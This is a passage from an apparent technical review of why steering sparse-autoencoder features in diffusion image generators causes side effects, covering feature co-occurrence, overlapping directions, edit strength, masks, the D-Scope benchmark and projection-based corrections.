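| Angry expression | Several, combined into one direction | Necklace and hair colour changed | Kamenetsky and colleagues |

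In the beach case, Tinaz and colleagues describe the result of adding feature 524 as a sandy texture. But their score used the average of all the words on the feature's list, so we can't tell from it whether the edit added sea, sand or both.

The colour and lighting features are unusual because the unexpected change is the opposite of the intended one. Subtracting too much of feature 3936 to tone down an orange tint, for example, might turn the picture blue. The hair feature has a more ordinary side effect, since using it to change the texture of the fur also changes its colour.

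In the book example, the edit put a second book in the right place, but the large book stayed where it was and the cup disappeared. Tinaz and colleagues edited every feature with "book" on its list, so the example doesn't show that any one of them turns cups into books.

There is much less evidence about whether steering a feature in a diffusion model changes a person's apparent age, gender or ethnicity. Xu and colleagues' benchmark for diffusion transformers includes changing straight hair to curly hair. It scores how well the edited region matches the request and how much the rest of the picture changes. If curlier hair also changed a person's apparent ethnicity, the second score might reflect a change in the face, but not what kind of change it was. The InterFaceGAN results are a good reason to check for such side effects.

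### A feature can represent more than its label

SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction from a few active features, so one feature can encode two attributes that nearly always appear together. If this explanation is right, the extra attribute should often accompany the intended one in the training pictures. The pictures that activate the feature should already show both attributes, and even a weak edit should add both.

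The beach feature matches the prediction about activating pictures. Each cell at the edited block covers 64 × 64 pixels of the finished picture, so a cell on the shoreline can contain both sea and sand. Self-attention also gives cells farther from the shoreline access to information about the rest of the scene.

Surkov and colleagues found similar examples in their picture of a professor sloth. Feature 2881 at down.2.1 was active on the suit there, but in other pictures it was most active on costumed characters in festive scenes. Feature 3119 was active on chains of lights, although it seems to represent party decorations in general. An experimenter who saw only the sloth picture might label these features "suit" and "string lights" and not expect an edit using them to make an office look like a party.

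Another feature at that block, 4539, matched the phrase "professor sloth". Reversing it removed the sloth's face, which looked like 3D animation. The feature may combine the subject with its visual style, but one picture isn't enough to separate the two.

Broader measurements also suggest that features capture several attributes at once. Surkov and colleagues calculated the CLIP similarity between pictures that strongly activated the same feature. For features at up.0.1, which mainly affects colour and texture, the average was 0.73, about halfway between the scores for random pairs of pictures (0.57) and pairs generated from the same prompt (0.89). If the features represented only colour or texture, the similarity would probably be lower, because CLIP similarity depends mostly on the pictures' content.

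A feature's label can leave out some of the attributes it changes. The word lists that Tinaz and colleagues made contain only the names of outlined objects, so they are unlikely to mention lighting, viewpoint or shape. The researchers noticed that several features were often active on the same food in a bowl, and suggested that one might represent "food" and another "round". Both could have the same food words on their lists, even though adding the second might make other things rounder.

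Labels written by AI models have weaknesses too. Shabalin and colleagues warn that their automatic labels may reflect simple properties of a picture, such as its colour. For features at down.2.1, Surkov and colleagues found the 100 prompts that best matched each caption GPT-4o had written. On average, the feature was active at any location in only 60% of the resulting pictures, compared with 6% for random prompts. A caption therefore often fails to describe exactly when its feature is active, though some of the misses may occur because the generator doesn't always draw what the prompt describes.

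The type of dictionary may also affect which attributes change together. Shabalin and colleagues compared SAEs with Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA), a method that uses actual activation vectors from the training data as its dictionary. The SAE features tended to represent concrete objects, while the ITDA features tended to represent colours, textures or regions. Adding a hat seems more likely to change several other attributes than adding a colour does, but the researchers didn't steer with the ITDA features, so this is a guess.

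There is fairly strong evidence that features are broader than their labels, but weaker evidence that co-occurrence in the training data causes this, because none of these studies counted how often the attributes appeared together. A researcher could test this on the beach feature by measuring the share of training pictures that show sea without sand, then training SAEs on sets of pictures in which that share is higher or lower. If co-occurrence is the cause, sea and sand should separate into different features as the share rises.

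### What activates a feature and what its direction adds

An accurate description of when a feature is active may not describe the effect of injecting it, because the SAE's encoder determines when the feature is active, while its decoder direction determines what an injection adds. Training encourages the encoder and decoder to match, but their weights are separate.

Suppose an activation has one entry for sand and one for sea, and every beach picture in the training data gives (3, 3). The encoder can compute the feature's coefficient from the sand entry alone, as 1.41 × 3 ≈ 4.24. If the feature's direction is (0.71, 0.71), the reconstruction is 4.24 × (0.71, 0.71), or about (3, 3). The feature would also be active for a desert, where the activation is (3, 0), but not for open water, so a researcher would reasonably label it "sand". But injecting 4 units of it would add about 2.8 units of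 sand and 2.8 units of sea.

Xu and colleagues suggest a difference of this kind to explain one of their results. They choose features by comparing a text query with the image patches that activate each feature. Improving this method produced edits that matched the query better, but did not consistently reduce changes to the rest of the picture. They consider it plausible that this happened because the method selects features by what activates them, whereas the effect on the surroundings depends on what the direction adds to the model, but they did not test this explanation.

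Surkov and colleagues partially tested this in SDXL Turbo by comparing GPT-4o's captions for the down.2.1 features with the pictures from their empty-prompt test. The average CLIP similarity was 0.19, compared with 0.21 for the activating pictures and 0.12 for random ones. This suggests that a feature at this block usually adds something close to what activates it. The test could still miss extra attributes, because a picture with both sand and sea can match the caption "sand" well.

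The match was worse at up.0.0, where the researchers saw no connection between the empty-prompt pictures and the pictures that activated the features. Features in mid.0 had little effect of any kind. The mismatch between what activates a feature and what it adds therefore seems worse in some parts of the network than in others.

### Overlapping directions

Two features can each represent one attribute and still interfere if their directions overlap. The cosine of the angle between them measures the overlap. It is 1 if the directions are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

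Suppose feature A has the direction (1, 0) and feature B has the direction (0.5, 0.87). Both have length one, and their cosine is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.87 = 0.5. Injecting 4 units of A adds (4, 0) to the activation. The amount this adds along B's direction is

4 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.87 = 2

Adding 4 units of feature A also moved the activation 2 units along feature B's direction. This affects the picture only if later layers respond to B's direction. B's SAE coefficient may not increase, because the encoder uses different weights from the decoder and keeps only the largest coefficients.

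This explanation makes distinctive predictions. Within the activations, the overlap works equally in both directions, so injecting 4 units of B also adds 2 units along A, and that amount is the same in every picture. The side effect should also disappear if the experimenter subtracts 0.5 × B from A to remove the shared part, because the resulting direction, (0.75, −0.43), has a cosine of 0 with B. InterFaceGAN used the same calculation to add glasses without ageing the face, which is good evidence that overlapping directions can cause side effects in GANs.

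Co-occurrence may still be the underlying cause, because it can make two directions overlap. If older people wear glasses more often in the training photographs, the fitted glasses direction will tend to point partly towards age. Overlap and co-occurrence are easier to tell apart when the SAE has only one feature for both attributes, as it may for sea and sand, because there is then no separate sea feature to subtract.

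Some overlap between feature directions is unavoidable in diffusion models. Surkov and colleagues note that a dictionary with more features than the activation has entries can't have all its directions at right angles. They also cite a result that a d-dimensional space can hold at least exp(dε² / 8) nearly perpendicular directions, with no two having a cosine above ε. Their activations have 1,280 entries, so with ε = 0.25 the formula gives exp(10), or about 22,000 directions, more than four times the 5,120 features in their SAEs.

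Two random directions in 1,280 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, positive or negative, so injecting 4 units of one would add or subtract only about 0.1 along the other. Crowding does not force features in a dictionary of this size to have a cosine as high as 0.5. If two features do, it is probably because they represent related things, which fits the observation that side effects are usually related to the intended change.

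The light and shadow features in SDXL Turbo are a good place to look for overlap. Strengthening feature 500 adds shadow and reversing it adds light, while feature 2727 does the opposite. An SAE's coefficients can't be negative, so it may need two features to represent a single scale from dark to light. If so, their directions should have a strongly negative cosine. If the cosine were −0.5, injecting 4 units of the shadow feature would subtract 2 units along the light feature's direction. Surkov and colleagues released their SAEs, so anyone can calculate the actual cosine.

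Tinaz and colleagues measured the similarity between features by comparing word vectors for the names on each feature's list, not the feature directions. The average similarity fell from 0.433 at the first step to 0.363 in the middle and 0.344 at the end, so the labels became more distinct as the picture formed. But features labelled "dog" and "cat" would count as similar even if their directions were at right angles, so we can't use these figures to determine whether feature directions overlap or whether injecting one feature also adds another.

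### Later layers and steps spread the edit

The rest of the network still runs after an edit, and it was trained to produce pictures whose parts fit together. If somebody adds a lamp to a dark room, later layers may brighten the wall behind it. If this explanation is right, an edit should change places where it added nothing, and the same edit should have different effects in different surroundings. Edits near the start of the network should also usually spread further, because more layers follow them.

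The measurements that Surkov and colleagues made in active and inactive areas come close to testing this, because scaling a feature adds nothing where it is inactive. Dividing the change in active areas by the change in inactive areas gives a rough measure of how well the edit stayed in place:

| Block, in network order | β = −10 | β = −5 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
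| mid.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| up.0.0 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| up.0.1 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.8 |

A ratio of 1 means the inactive area changed as much as the active one. (As before, this assumes that the original caption has the two areas the wrong way round.) At every strength, the ratio rises from the first block to the last, as this explanation predicts. Each grid cell covers many pixels, and the decoder blends neighbouring cells, so some of the change in inactive areas may come from blurring at the edges, but this can't easily explain the large differences between blocks.

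The cause is harder to identify because the blocks also have different roles. Features at down.2.1 affect composition, so they might change the whole picture even if fewer layers followed them. But the original edit added nothing in the inactive areas, so later computation must have spread most of the change to them.

The same explanation fits the GAN doors that appeared on church walls but not in the sky, and the anime feature that Shabalin and colleagues found to work only with a related prompt. Overlap between directions can't explain these differences by itself, since the same injection adds the same vector in every picture.

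The tea cup is another plausible example. By the middle steps, the network had already begun to form an object in the top-left quarter. When the edit added book features there, the remaining layers and steps combined them with the cup-shaped region into a coherent object, a small book. Turning an existing object into a book may have been easier than creating one on an empty table, which would explain why the cup disappeared but the large book stayed.

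An edit has another chance to spread at each later denoising step, because each step starts from the latent that the previous one changed. This may be why early style edits rearrange the scene, and why a deleted object can reappear elsewhere. When Xu and colleagues applied features from a fast transformer to its slower teacher model, the typical change outside the mask rose by about half. A direction calculated from complete activations, without an SAE, showed a similar increase, which suggests that the longer denoising process, rather than the features, was responsible. However, Xu and colleagues edited every step, so the slower model also received more edits.

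To test how an edit spreads to the rest of the image, an experimenter could edit a feature at a single step and replace the later self-attention weights with those from the unedited image. If the surroundings then stayed the same, the change must have spread through those weights. If they still changed, the experimenter would need to check other routes, such as the values that attention carries or the convolutional layers of a U-Net.

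### Strengths outside the normal range

A strong injection can produce activations that the network never encountered in training. Later layers may then respond badly, even if the feature represents a single attribute and overlaps with nothing else. If this causes the side effects, weak edits should be clean, side effects should grow faster than the intended effect as the injection gets stronger, and injecting a random vector of the same length should do similar damage.

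Normalisation is one way this could happen. Transformers usually rescale each activation vector before a layer uses it, so a large addition shrinks everything else. Suppose the injected direction is at right angles to the original activation, and ρ is the injection's length divided by the activation's length. After rescaling, the original content keeps this fraction of its size:

1 / √(1 + ρ²)

Injecting a feature at strength ρ partly suppresses every other feature at the same location. The loss is about 1% at ρ = 0.15, 4% at 0.30, and 45% at 1.5, the largest strength Xu and colleagues tried. For weak edits, doubling the strength roughly quadruples the loss.

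Whether a given strength is extreme also depends on the direction. Shabalin and colleagues found that most of the variance in FLUX.1's activations lies in a few dozen directions. Suppose activations normally vary by 100 units along one direction and by 2 along another. An injection of 30 units is ordinary along the first but 15 times the normal variation along the second. Xu and colleagues measure strength relative to the length of the whole activation, which doesn't correct for this difference. If their models' activations are similarly uneven, the same ρ could be mild for one feature and extreme for another.

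In the red-dress example, side effects did grow faster than the benefit when the strength doubled. Activations outside the normal range could also explain the artefacts from steering FLUX.1 at every step and the distortions from trying to move objects in the middle steps. However, a larger edit would also give later layers a larger change to spread.

Measurements from SDXL Turbo partly support this. When Surkov and colleagues raised β from 5 to 10, the change in inactive areas grew by 34% to 96%, depending on the block, and the change in active areas grew by 27% to 80%. The change in inactive areas grew more at every block, so the edits became less local as they became stronger. When the researchers reversed features instead, moving from β = −5 to −10, the edits became less local at only two of the four blocks.

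Both strengths are extreme, since β = 5 already multiplies a feature's coefficient by six. The experiment therefore can't show whether side effects would disappear at ordinary strengths.

In the active areas, reversing features at β = −5 changed the picture more than strengthening them at β = 5 at all four blocks. At down.2.1, for example, the change was 124.2 compared with 101.4. This could be because negative coefficients don't normally occur, which should make reversal especially disruptive. But the features were already very active in these pictures. A bright patch has much more room to darken than to brighten, so reversal might change it more even if nothing unusual happened inside the network.

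A test with random directions would be more informative. The closest available result comes from the style-suppression experiments by Xu and colleagues. When they edited a feature chosen for a different style, the picture's own style almost always survived. But their method edits a feature only where it is sufficiently active, and a feature for a different style may have been inactive in most of the picture. The edit could therefore have been harmless because it changed very little, so the result doesn't establish that an edit needs the right direction to have much effect.

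Excessive strength may explain a distorted picture, but it doesn't explain the specific changes in the table, such as why the glasses direction ages a face or why a hair-texture feature turns fur brown. Those changes require a feature that represents both attributes, directions that overlap, or later layers that connect the two attributes.

An experimenter can check how much of a side effect comes from strength by repeating the edit at several levels, starting with one that barely produces the intended change. For example, an edit meant to change texture may also change colour. If a quarter of the strength gives about a quarter of each change, the feature probably represents both texture and colour, or its direction overlaps with one for colour. If the colour stays the same until the edit is strong, the experimenter can use a weaker edit.

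## How are side effects measured, and what reduces them?

Measuring side effects takes at least two scores, one for how much of the requested change happened and one for how much else changed. The D-Scope benchmark, which Xu and colleagues published in September 2026, reports both scores for single features in diffusion transformers. One well-chosen feature produced most of the requested change, but it disturbed the surroundings somewhat more, relative to that change, than a direction computed without an SAE did. Lowering the strength of the edit is the best-supported way to reduce side effects. Limiting the edit to a masked region or to certain steps probably helps too, although few experiments isolate the effect of either.

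### The D-Scope benchmark

The benchmark has 1,000 cases, made from 100 target concepts with ten source prompts each. The concepts fall into five equal groups: colour, material, texture or pattern, local appearance (such as curly hair), and local state or geometry (such as an open umbrella). For each concept, five source prompts don't specify the attribute and five contradict it. If the target is a rose in full bloom, a prompt of the first kind mentions a rose and one of the second kind mentions a closed rose bud.

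Each edit repeats the source generation with one feature's direction added at every denoising step, but only inside the outline of the target object. Xu and colleagues tried ten strengths, from ρ = 0.05 to ρ = 1.5, measured relative to the size of a typical activation.

The score for the requested change comes from SigLIP 2, an image-text model similar to CLIP. It compares a crop around the object with the target description:

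gain = similarity after the edit − similarity before the edit

LPIPS-out, the score for the rest of the picture, is the average LPIPS distance over the area more than 12 pixels outside the outline. For each case, the researchers chose the strength with the highest gain and measured LPIPS-out on the picture produced at that strength. Scores from this benchmark are given below in thousandths.

The tests covered two one-step models, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, with 15 SAEs for each. They also covered SANA, SANA-Sprint's slower teacher model, using SANA-Sprint's SAEs.

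### Direct and contrastive choice

The user supplies a description such as "red dress", and the method has to find one suitable feature among 18,432. Beforehand, it collects the 64 image patches that activate each feature most strongly, all from different pictures, and averages their SigLIP 2 embeddings, giving more weight to stronger activations. It skips features active in fewer than 64 of the 10,000 catalogue pictures.

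Direct choice takes the feature whose average is closest to the embedding of "red dress". Contrastive choice subtracts the embedding of a reference description, such as "dress", from that embedding and takes the feature closest to the difference. If the source prompt specifies another attribute, the reference describes that attribute instead.

Suppose the embeddings have two entries, for "dress" and "red". The description "red dress" is (0.8, 0.6), and "dress" is (1, 0). One feature's patches show dresses and average (1, 0), while another feature's patches show red things and average (0.2, 0.98). Direct choice scores the dress feature 0.8 and the red feature about 0.75. It therefore picks the dress feature, which is of little use for recolouring a dress. Contrastive choice uses the difference between the descriptions, (−0.2, 0.6), rescaled to (−0.32, 0.95). This scores the dress feature −0.32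 and the red feature 0.87.

Contrastive choice raised the average gain for all 15 dictionaries in all three models. Its effect on the surroundings was mixed:

| Model | Gain, direct | Gain, contrastive | Outside change, direct | Outside change, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 21.8 | 30.6 | 160.9 | 160.1 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 17.9 | 19.9 | 57.6 | 52.2 |
| SANA (teacher) | 19.8 | 28.4 | 221.7 | 238.5 |

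These are averages over the dictionaries. Outside change fell for 8 of the 15 dictionaries in SANA-Sprint and 14 in Nitro, but rose for all 15 in the teacher. Xu and colleagues conclude that better control of the target doesn't guarantee less change in the rest of the picture.

That is correct, but it slightly understates the benefit of contrastive choice. In the teacher model, the gain rose by 44% and the outside change by only 8%. A user who wanted only as much gain as direct choice provides could probably get it with less disturbance by using the contrastive feature at a lower strength. A comparison at equal gain would settle this, and the researchers could make one from the pictures they already have at ten strengths.

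### One feature against a dense direction

For comparison, the researchers built a dense direction for each case. They generated a second picture from a full target prompt, averaged the activations inside the outline in each picture, and subtracted the source average from the target average. They then added this direction with the same mask and range of strengths. They also recorded the results of using the target prompt alone with the same noise.

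| Model | Method | Gain | Outside change | Outside change per unit of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | Best dictionary, one feature | 33.4 | 165.6 | 5.0 |
| SANA-Sprint | Dense direction | 38.8 | 147.4 | 3.8 |
| SANA-Sprint | Target prompt | 37.9 | 392.8 | 10.4 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | Best dictionary, one feature | 22.6 | 54.3 | 2.4 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | Dense direction | 29.0 | 59.5 | 2.1 |
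| Nitro-1-PixArt | Target prompt | 36.4 | 289.6 | 8.0 |
| SANA (teacher) | Best dictionary, one feature | 30.0 | 242.0 | 8.1 |
| SANA (teacher) | Dense direction | 34.8 | 219.2 | 6.3 |
| SANA (teacher) | Target prompt | 39.3 | 421.1 | 10.7 |

(Two Nitro dictionaries tied at 22.6, and the table shows the one with less outside change.)

The best dictionaries reached 86% of the dense direction's gain in SANA-Sprint, 78% in Nitro and 86% in the teacher, even though the method is never given a target picture. Averaged over all 15 dictionaries, the figures are 79%, 69% and 82%, so the result doesn't depend on one unusually good SAE.

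In SANA-Sprint, the single feature changed the area outside the mask 12% more than the dense direction did and produced 14% less gain. The dense direction had the smaller side effect there even though it carries every average difference between the two target regions. It could still cause more unwanted changes inside the mask, where the benchmark doesn't score them separately.

### What the two scores leave out

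Xu and colleagues chose each strength by gain alone, so the table shows the outside changes at the strength with the highest gain. Suppose a strength of 0.15 gives a gain of 20.0 and an outside change of 80, while 0.30 gives 20.1 and 150. The benchmark would report the stronger edit, though almost any user would prefer the weaker one.

SigLIP 2 also finds the feature, scores the edit and selects the strength, so any quirk in how it represents "red dress" can help an edit at all three stages. Choosing the best of ten strengths inflates the gains further. The weakest edit barely changes the picture and has a gain near zero, so even a useless feature would tend to end up slightly above zero. The results include no random direction to show the size of this inflation. The comparison with the dense direction is fairer, because the dense direction had the same choice of strengths.

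Neither score follows the object's outline exactly. The crop extends 15% beyond the object's bounding box on every side, so some of the gain can come from the surroundings. In SANA-Sprint, each token covers 32 × 32 pixels, so the 12-pixel margin is less than half a token wide and an edit at the edge of the mask can easily spill past the margin. Nitro's tokens cover 16 × 16 pixels, which may partly explain why its outside changes are smaller.

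Side effects are harder to measure when an edit changes an object's shape, because the mask follows the object's outline in the source picture. A closed umbrella gets a narrow mask, so if the edit opens it, most of the new canopy lies outside the mask and LPIPS-out counts it as a side effect. Local state and geometry were harder to edit with single features than colour and texture were. Some of that difficulty may come from the masks.

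No separate score measures unwanted changes inside the outline. An edit that turns a green dress red but also removes its sleeves could get a full gain and a low LPIPS-out. Attribute dependency, the GAN measure from the previous section, was designed for this kind of problem. It could be adapted by using a vision-language model to identify sleeve length, fabric and pattern before and after each edit. The model would first need to be checked on real photographs, in case it associates red dresses with particular cuts.

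### Masks

Xu and colleagues didn't run the same feature with and without its mask, but comparing the masked dense direction with the unmasked target prompt gives a rough idea of how much a mask reduces changes to the surroundings. In SANA-Sprint the two had almost the same gain, but the dense edit changed the surroundings by 147.4 and the prompt change by 392.8. This difference overstates the mask's effect, because a new prompt also acts throughout the network, whereas the dense edit adds one average vector at one layer.

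Even with a mask, an LPIPS-out of 165.6 is a visible change in areas the edit never touched directly. Self-attention and later layers can spread an edit beyond any mask, as explained in the previous section.

Using a mask requires an extra generation and a segmentation model, and it can block changes that should happen. If a dress turns red, for example, its reflection in a mirror should turn red too. When the edit removes an object, a mask can let the object reappear elsewhere, as happened in RIEBench.

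One alternative is to use the activations to determine where to steer. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) adjusts the strength to the input and tests this on DMD2, a one-step image generator. The aim was to blur a picture only if it contained a chosen object. As the strength rose, plain steering blurred pictures with and without the object about equally. The adaptive version sometimes concentrated the blur on the object, such as a banana on a napkin, but it usually spread the blur more widely. An outline from a segmentation model seems safer for now, at least when the object already exists in the source picture.

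### Lower strength

The simplest evidence for using less strength is the red-dress edit with feature 5824, where doubling ρ nearly doubled the outside change with no gain. That is only one feature in one picture, but the style-suppression experiment by Xu and colleagues includes a broader, apparently unintentional test of strength.

That experiment used one feature to suppress each of ten styles. Wherever the feature was active enough, the experiment multiplied its coefficient by the negative of its average in the target style, which is the reversal rule from Cywiński and Deja with γ = −1.

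The size of this edit depends on the units of the activations. If the average is 2 and the old coefficient is 3, the new one is −6. If the SAE receives activations multiplied by two, the average is 4, the old coefficient is 6 and the new one is −24. That is −12 in the original units, twice the earlier value.

The SAEs did receive activations at different scales. One setting, LayerNorm, gave vectors with a length of about 1,152. Another, RMS, divided all activations by a fixed number and gave a typical length of about 34. The rule should therefore push much harder with LayerNorm, and the results for the TopK SAEs look as if it did:

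| Model | Input setting | Target style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Target style lost with a wrong feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | RMS | 19.5% | 96.5% | 92.5% | 3.5% |
| SANA-Sprint | LayerNorm | 73.5% | 79.5% | 76.2% | 22.5% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | RMS | 14.5% | 98.6% | 97.0% | 1.2% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | LayerNorm | 73.5% | 70.9% | 78.5% | 23.5% |

For the last column, the researchers applied the edit for a different style as a control. With RMS, the wrong feature had no measurable effect, since the classifiers miss about 3.5% and 1.2% of styles even in unedited pictures. With LayerNorm, the wrong feature removed the style in more than a fifth of pictures, so some of the 73.5% is general damage that any strong edit might cause.

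The SAEs were trained separately, and the LayerNorm edits also went through an extra rescaling step, so they may differ in more than strength. The researchers don't offer this explanation.

The recommended dictionaries are the ones that removed the target style most often while keeping at least 90% of both other styles and objects. They removed it in 53.8% of pictures in SANA-Sprint and 44.0% in Nitro. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because the dictionaries were chosen using the same pictures. Removal also varied widely between styles. In SANA-Sprint, the chosen dictionary removed Mosaic every time but Neon Lines only 2.5% of the time, while in Nitro the figures were 32.5% and 90%, so a strength that works for one style may be far too weak for another.

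Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, compared two ways of setting the strength for each concept. The experiments removed 20 kinds of object from SDXL Turbo's pictures, using sets of features at down.2.1. A cheap method trained a linear classifier on stored activations and took the weakest edit that hid the object from it. An expensive method generated pictures at several strengths and kept the best compromise between removing the object and preserving others. Baker tested both on ESSI, a new way of choosing features, and on SAeUron:

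| Features from | Strength from | Target removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI | Stored activations | 67.6% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 9.9 |
| ESSI | Generated pictures | 82.7% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 10.4 |
| SAeUron | Stored activations | 72.2% | 97.8% | 96.6% | 14.1 |
| SAeUron | Generated pictures | 93.7% | 98.3% | 96.9% | 15.1 |

Here FID measures how far the edit moved the whole set of 1,000 pictures, 50 of which were supposed to change. Choosing the strength from real pictures removed many more objects, with no loss in the other two kinds of accuracy. The classifier sees only one block, and later blocks can restore an object that it no longer detects. (For SAeUron, the expensive search also chose the number of features, so strength may not deserve all the credit. The search also used the same 50 styles as the final test.)

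ESSI needs about 9,000 times fewer operations than SAeUron to find its features, but generating pictures to search for the edit's strength reduces the overall saving to a factor of about eight. The extra computing time is worth it for a single edit that somebody plans to use repeatedly.

### When no strength works

Sometimes a weak edit leaves the object in place and a strong one ruins the picture. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, show this for removing horses with SAeUron and with SAEmnesia, which Cassano had helped develop. At a typical strength, the edited activations had a wider and flatter distribution than the unedited ones, which is consistent with the idea that strong reversals push activations outside the normal range.

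Their equation for these two methods replaces the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction, although Cywiński and Deja keep the part that the SAE can't reconstruct. If the experiment followed the printed equation, losing that part could account for some of the damage, but it can't easily explain why the damage grew with strength.

The paper's remedy uses the SAE only to find the object. To remove a horse, for example, it finds each location where a horse feature is more active than average and replaces the whole activation vector there with one from a randomly chosen location without the horse. This removes the need to tune a strength. The paper reports an average score of up to 95.33% on UnlearnCanvas, 3.82% better than the leading SAE method for removing objects.

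Cassano and colleagues argue that the edited activations stay within the model's normal range because every vector comes from an ordinary run. That is true of each vector separately, but the arrangement can still be unusual, such as a patch of sky in the middle of a meadow. The method suits objects better than styles, because if a feature is active everywhere, there is no location without it to copy from, and the method uses random noise instead. It also can't strengthen or add anything.

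### Restricting the steps

The D-Scope benchmark edits every denoising step, so it provides no evidence about timing. Its two one-step models offer no choice of which steps to edit. The slower teacher would be a good model for testing whether limiting edits to some steps reduces side effects, because its edits spread further than SANA-Sprint's, and the cases, masks and features already exist.

The best evidence still comes from the style edits in Stable Diffusion v1.4, which worked better in the middle steps than in the early ones. Starting a change of colour or texture after the early steps therefore seems fairly safe, though a change that starts too late has almost no effect.

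With a gradual schedule, such as the one Kamenetsky and colleagues use for prompt embeddings, the user doesn't have to choose an exact starting step. *SteeringDiffusion* (2026) builds a similar emphasis on late steps into a small trained adapter. The adapter changes activations according to the prompt and the step, and the user can adjust its overall strength. It doesn't use SAE features, so its results can't show how much a late schedule would help when those features are used.

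*Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) tested edits to diffusion models that write text, but not to image generators. The edits balanced control and quality better when they were concentrated on the steps where an attribute forms than when they were applied equally to every step.

### Better feature choice

Choosing features by contrasting two descriptions improves the intended change and requires only one extra description. The evidence for this improvement is strong, but the evidence that the method also preserves the rest of the image is weaker.

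Baker tries to exclude irrelevant features earlier. ESSI ranks features by their activity inside the outlines of objects, so that a feature for grass doesn't rank highly for horses just because horses often stand on it. In the comparison above, ESSI's features disturbed other pictures less than SAeUron's but also removed fewer objects. The two methods also differ in the number of features and the rule for applying the edit, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of the outlines.

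Baker also tested insertion, with a score called the editing precision ratio. It divides the change in a classifier's score for the inserted object by the average change in its scores for the 19 other objects. ESSI's best result was 2.64, and SAeUron's was 2.59. The ratio ignores the direction of each change, so making a picture look less like a sandwich would also count towards inserting one. It also penalises successful replacements, because turning bears into sandwiches should lower the score for bears.

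For edits to the prompt embedding, Kamenetsky and colleagues divide each feature's coefficient under the new prompt by its coefficient under the old one, and keep only features with a high ratio. In their illustrations, this preserved a person's identity better than moving along the unfiltered difference between the two embeddings. But a ratio can favour trivial features. One that rises from 0 to 0.1 may rank above one that rises from 1 to 5, because the first feature's denominator is almost zero.

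All these methods choose a feature by what activates it, which is only a partial guide to what it adds. It is more direct to try several candidates on a few pictures and keep the one that causes the least change outside the target at the required gain. With five candidates, four strengths and ten test pictures, this takes 200 generations, which is quick in a one-step model but slow in a 50-step one. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) used easily computed statistics to predict which features would steer language models with fewer side effects. Its success varied by model, and it didn't test the method on images.

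### Projecting out correlated directions

InterFaceGAN's glasses edit is still the clearest evidence for subtracting the overlap between two directions. If directions A and B have length one and the cosine between them is c, the corrected direction is A − c × B.

The correction also removes some of the intended direction. The corrected vector keeps only 1 − c² of its original component along A, so the experimenter has to add more of it to get the same effect:

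| Cosine between A and B | Intended component lost | Length of edit needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 1.02 times the original |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1.15 times |
| 0.9 | 81% | 2.29 times |

The correction has almost no drawbacks when the overlap is small, but a large overlap requires a longer edit, which may push activations further outside their normal range and cause new side effects. In that case, the two attributes may be too closely connected in the model for projection to separate them.

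Recent diffusion work applies projection to velocities (the network's predictions of how the latent should change) instead of to single features. *h-Flow* (2026) splits an edit's velocity into a part that points along the velocity for reconstructing the source picture and a part at right angles to it. It discards the first part, arguing that this part damages the source's structure when the user increases the edit strength. *FlowDC* (2025) handles several edits at once by subtracting from each one its overlap with those already processed. The order of the edits therefore matters, since the first stays whole and later ones lose whatever they share with it.

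Even when the directions for two attributes are at right angles, changing one attribute can still change the other in the finished picture, because later layers can connect them. *AttDiff-GAN* (2026) edits faces with a separately trained network instead of fixed directions, because directions for different attributes are often not at right angles. Training that network requires data for each attribute, whereas projection needs only the two directions. For an SAE feature, calculating the cosine between the two directions before projecting takes almost no time, and a value near zero means that projection has almost nothing to remove.
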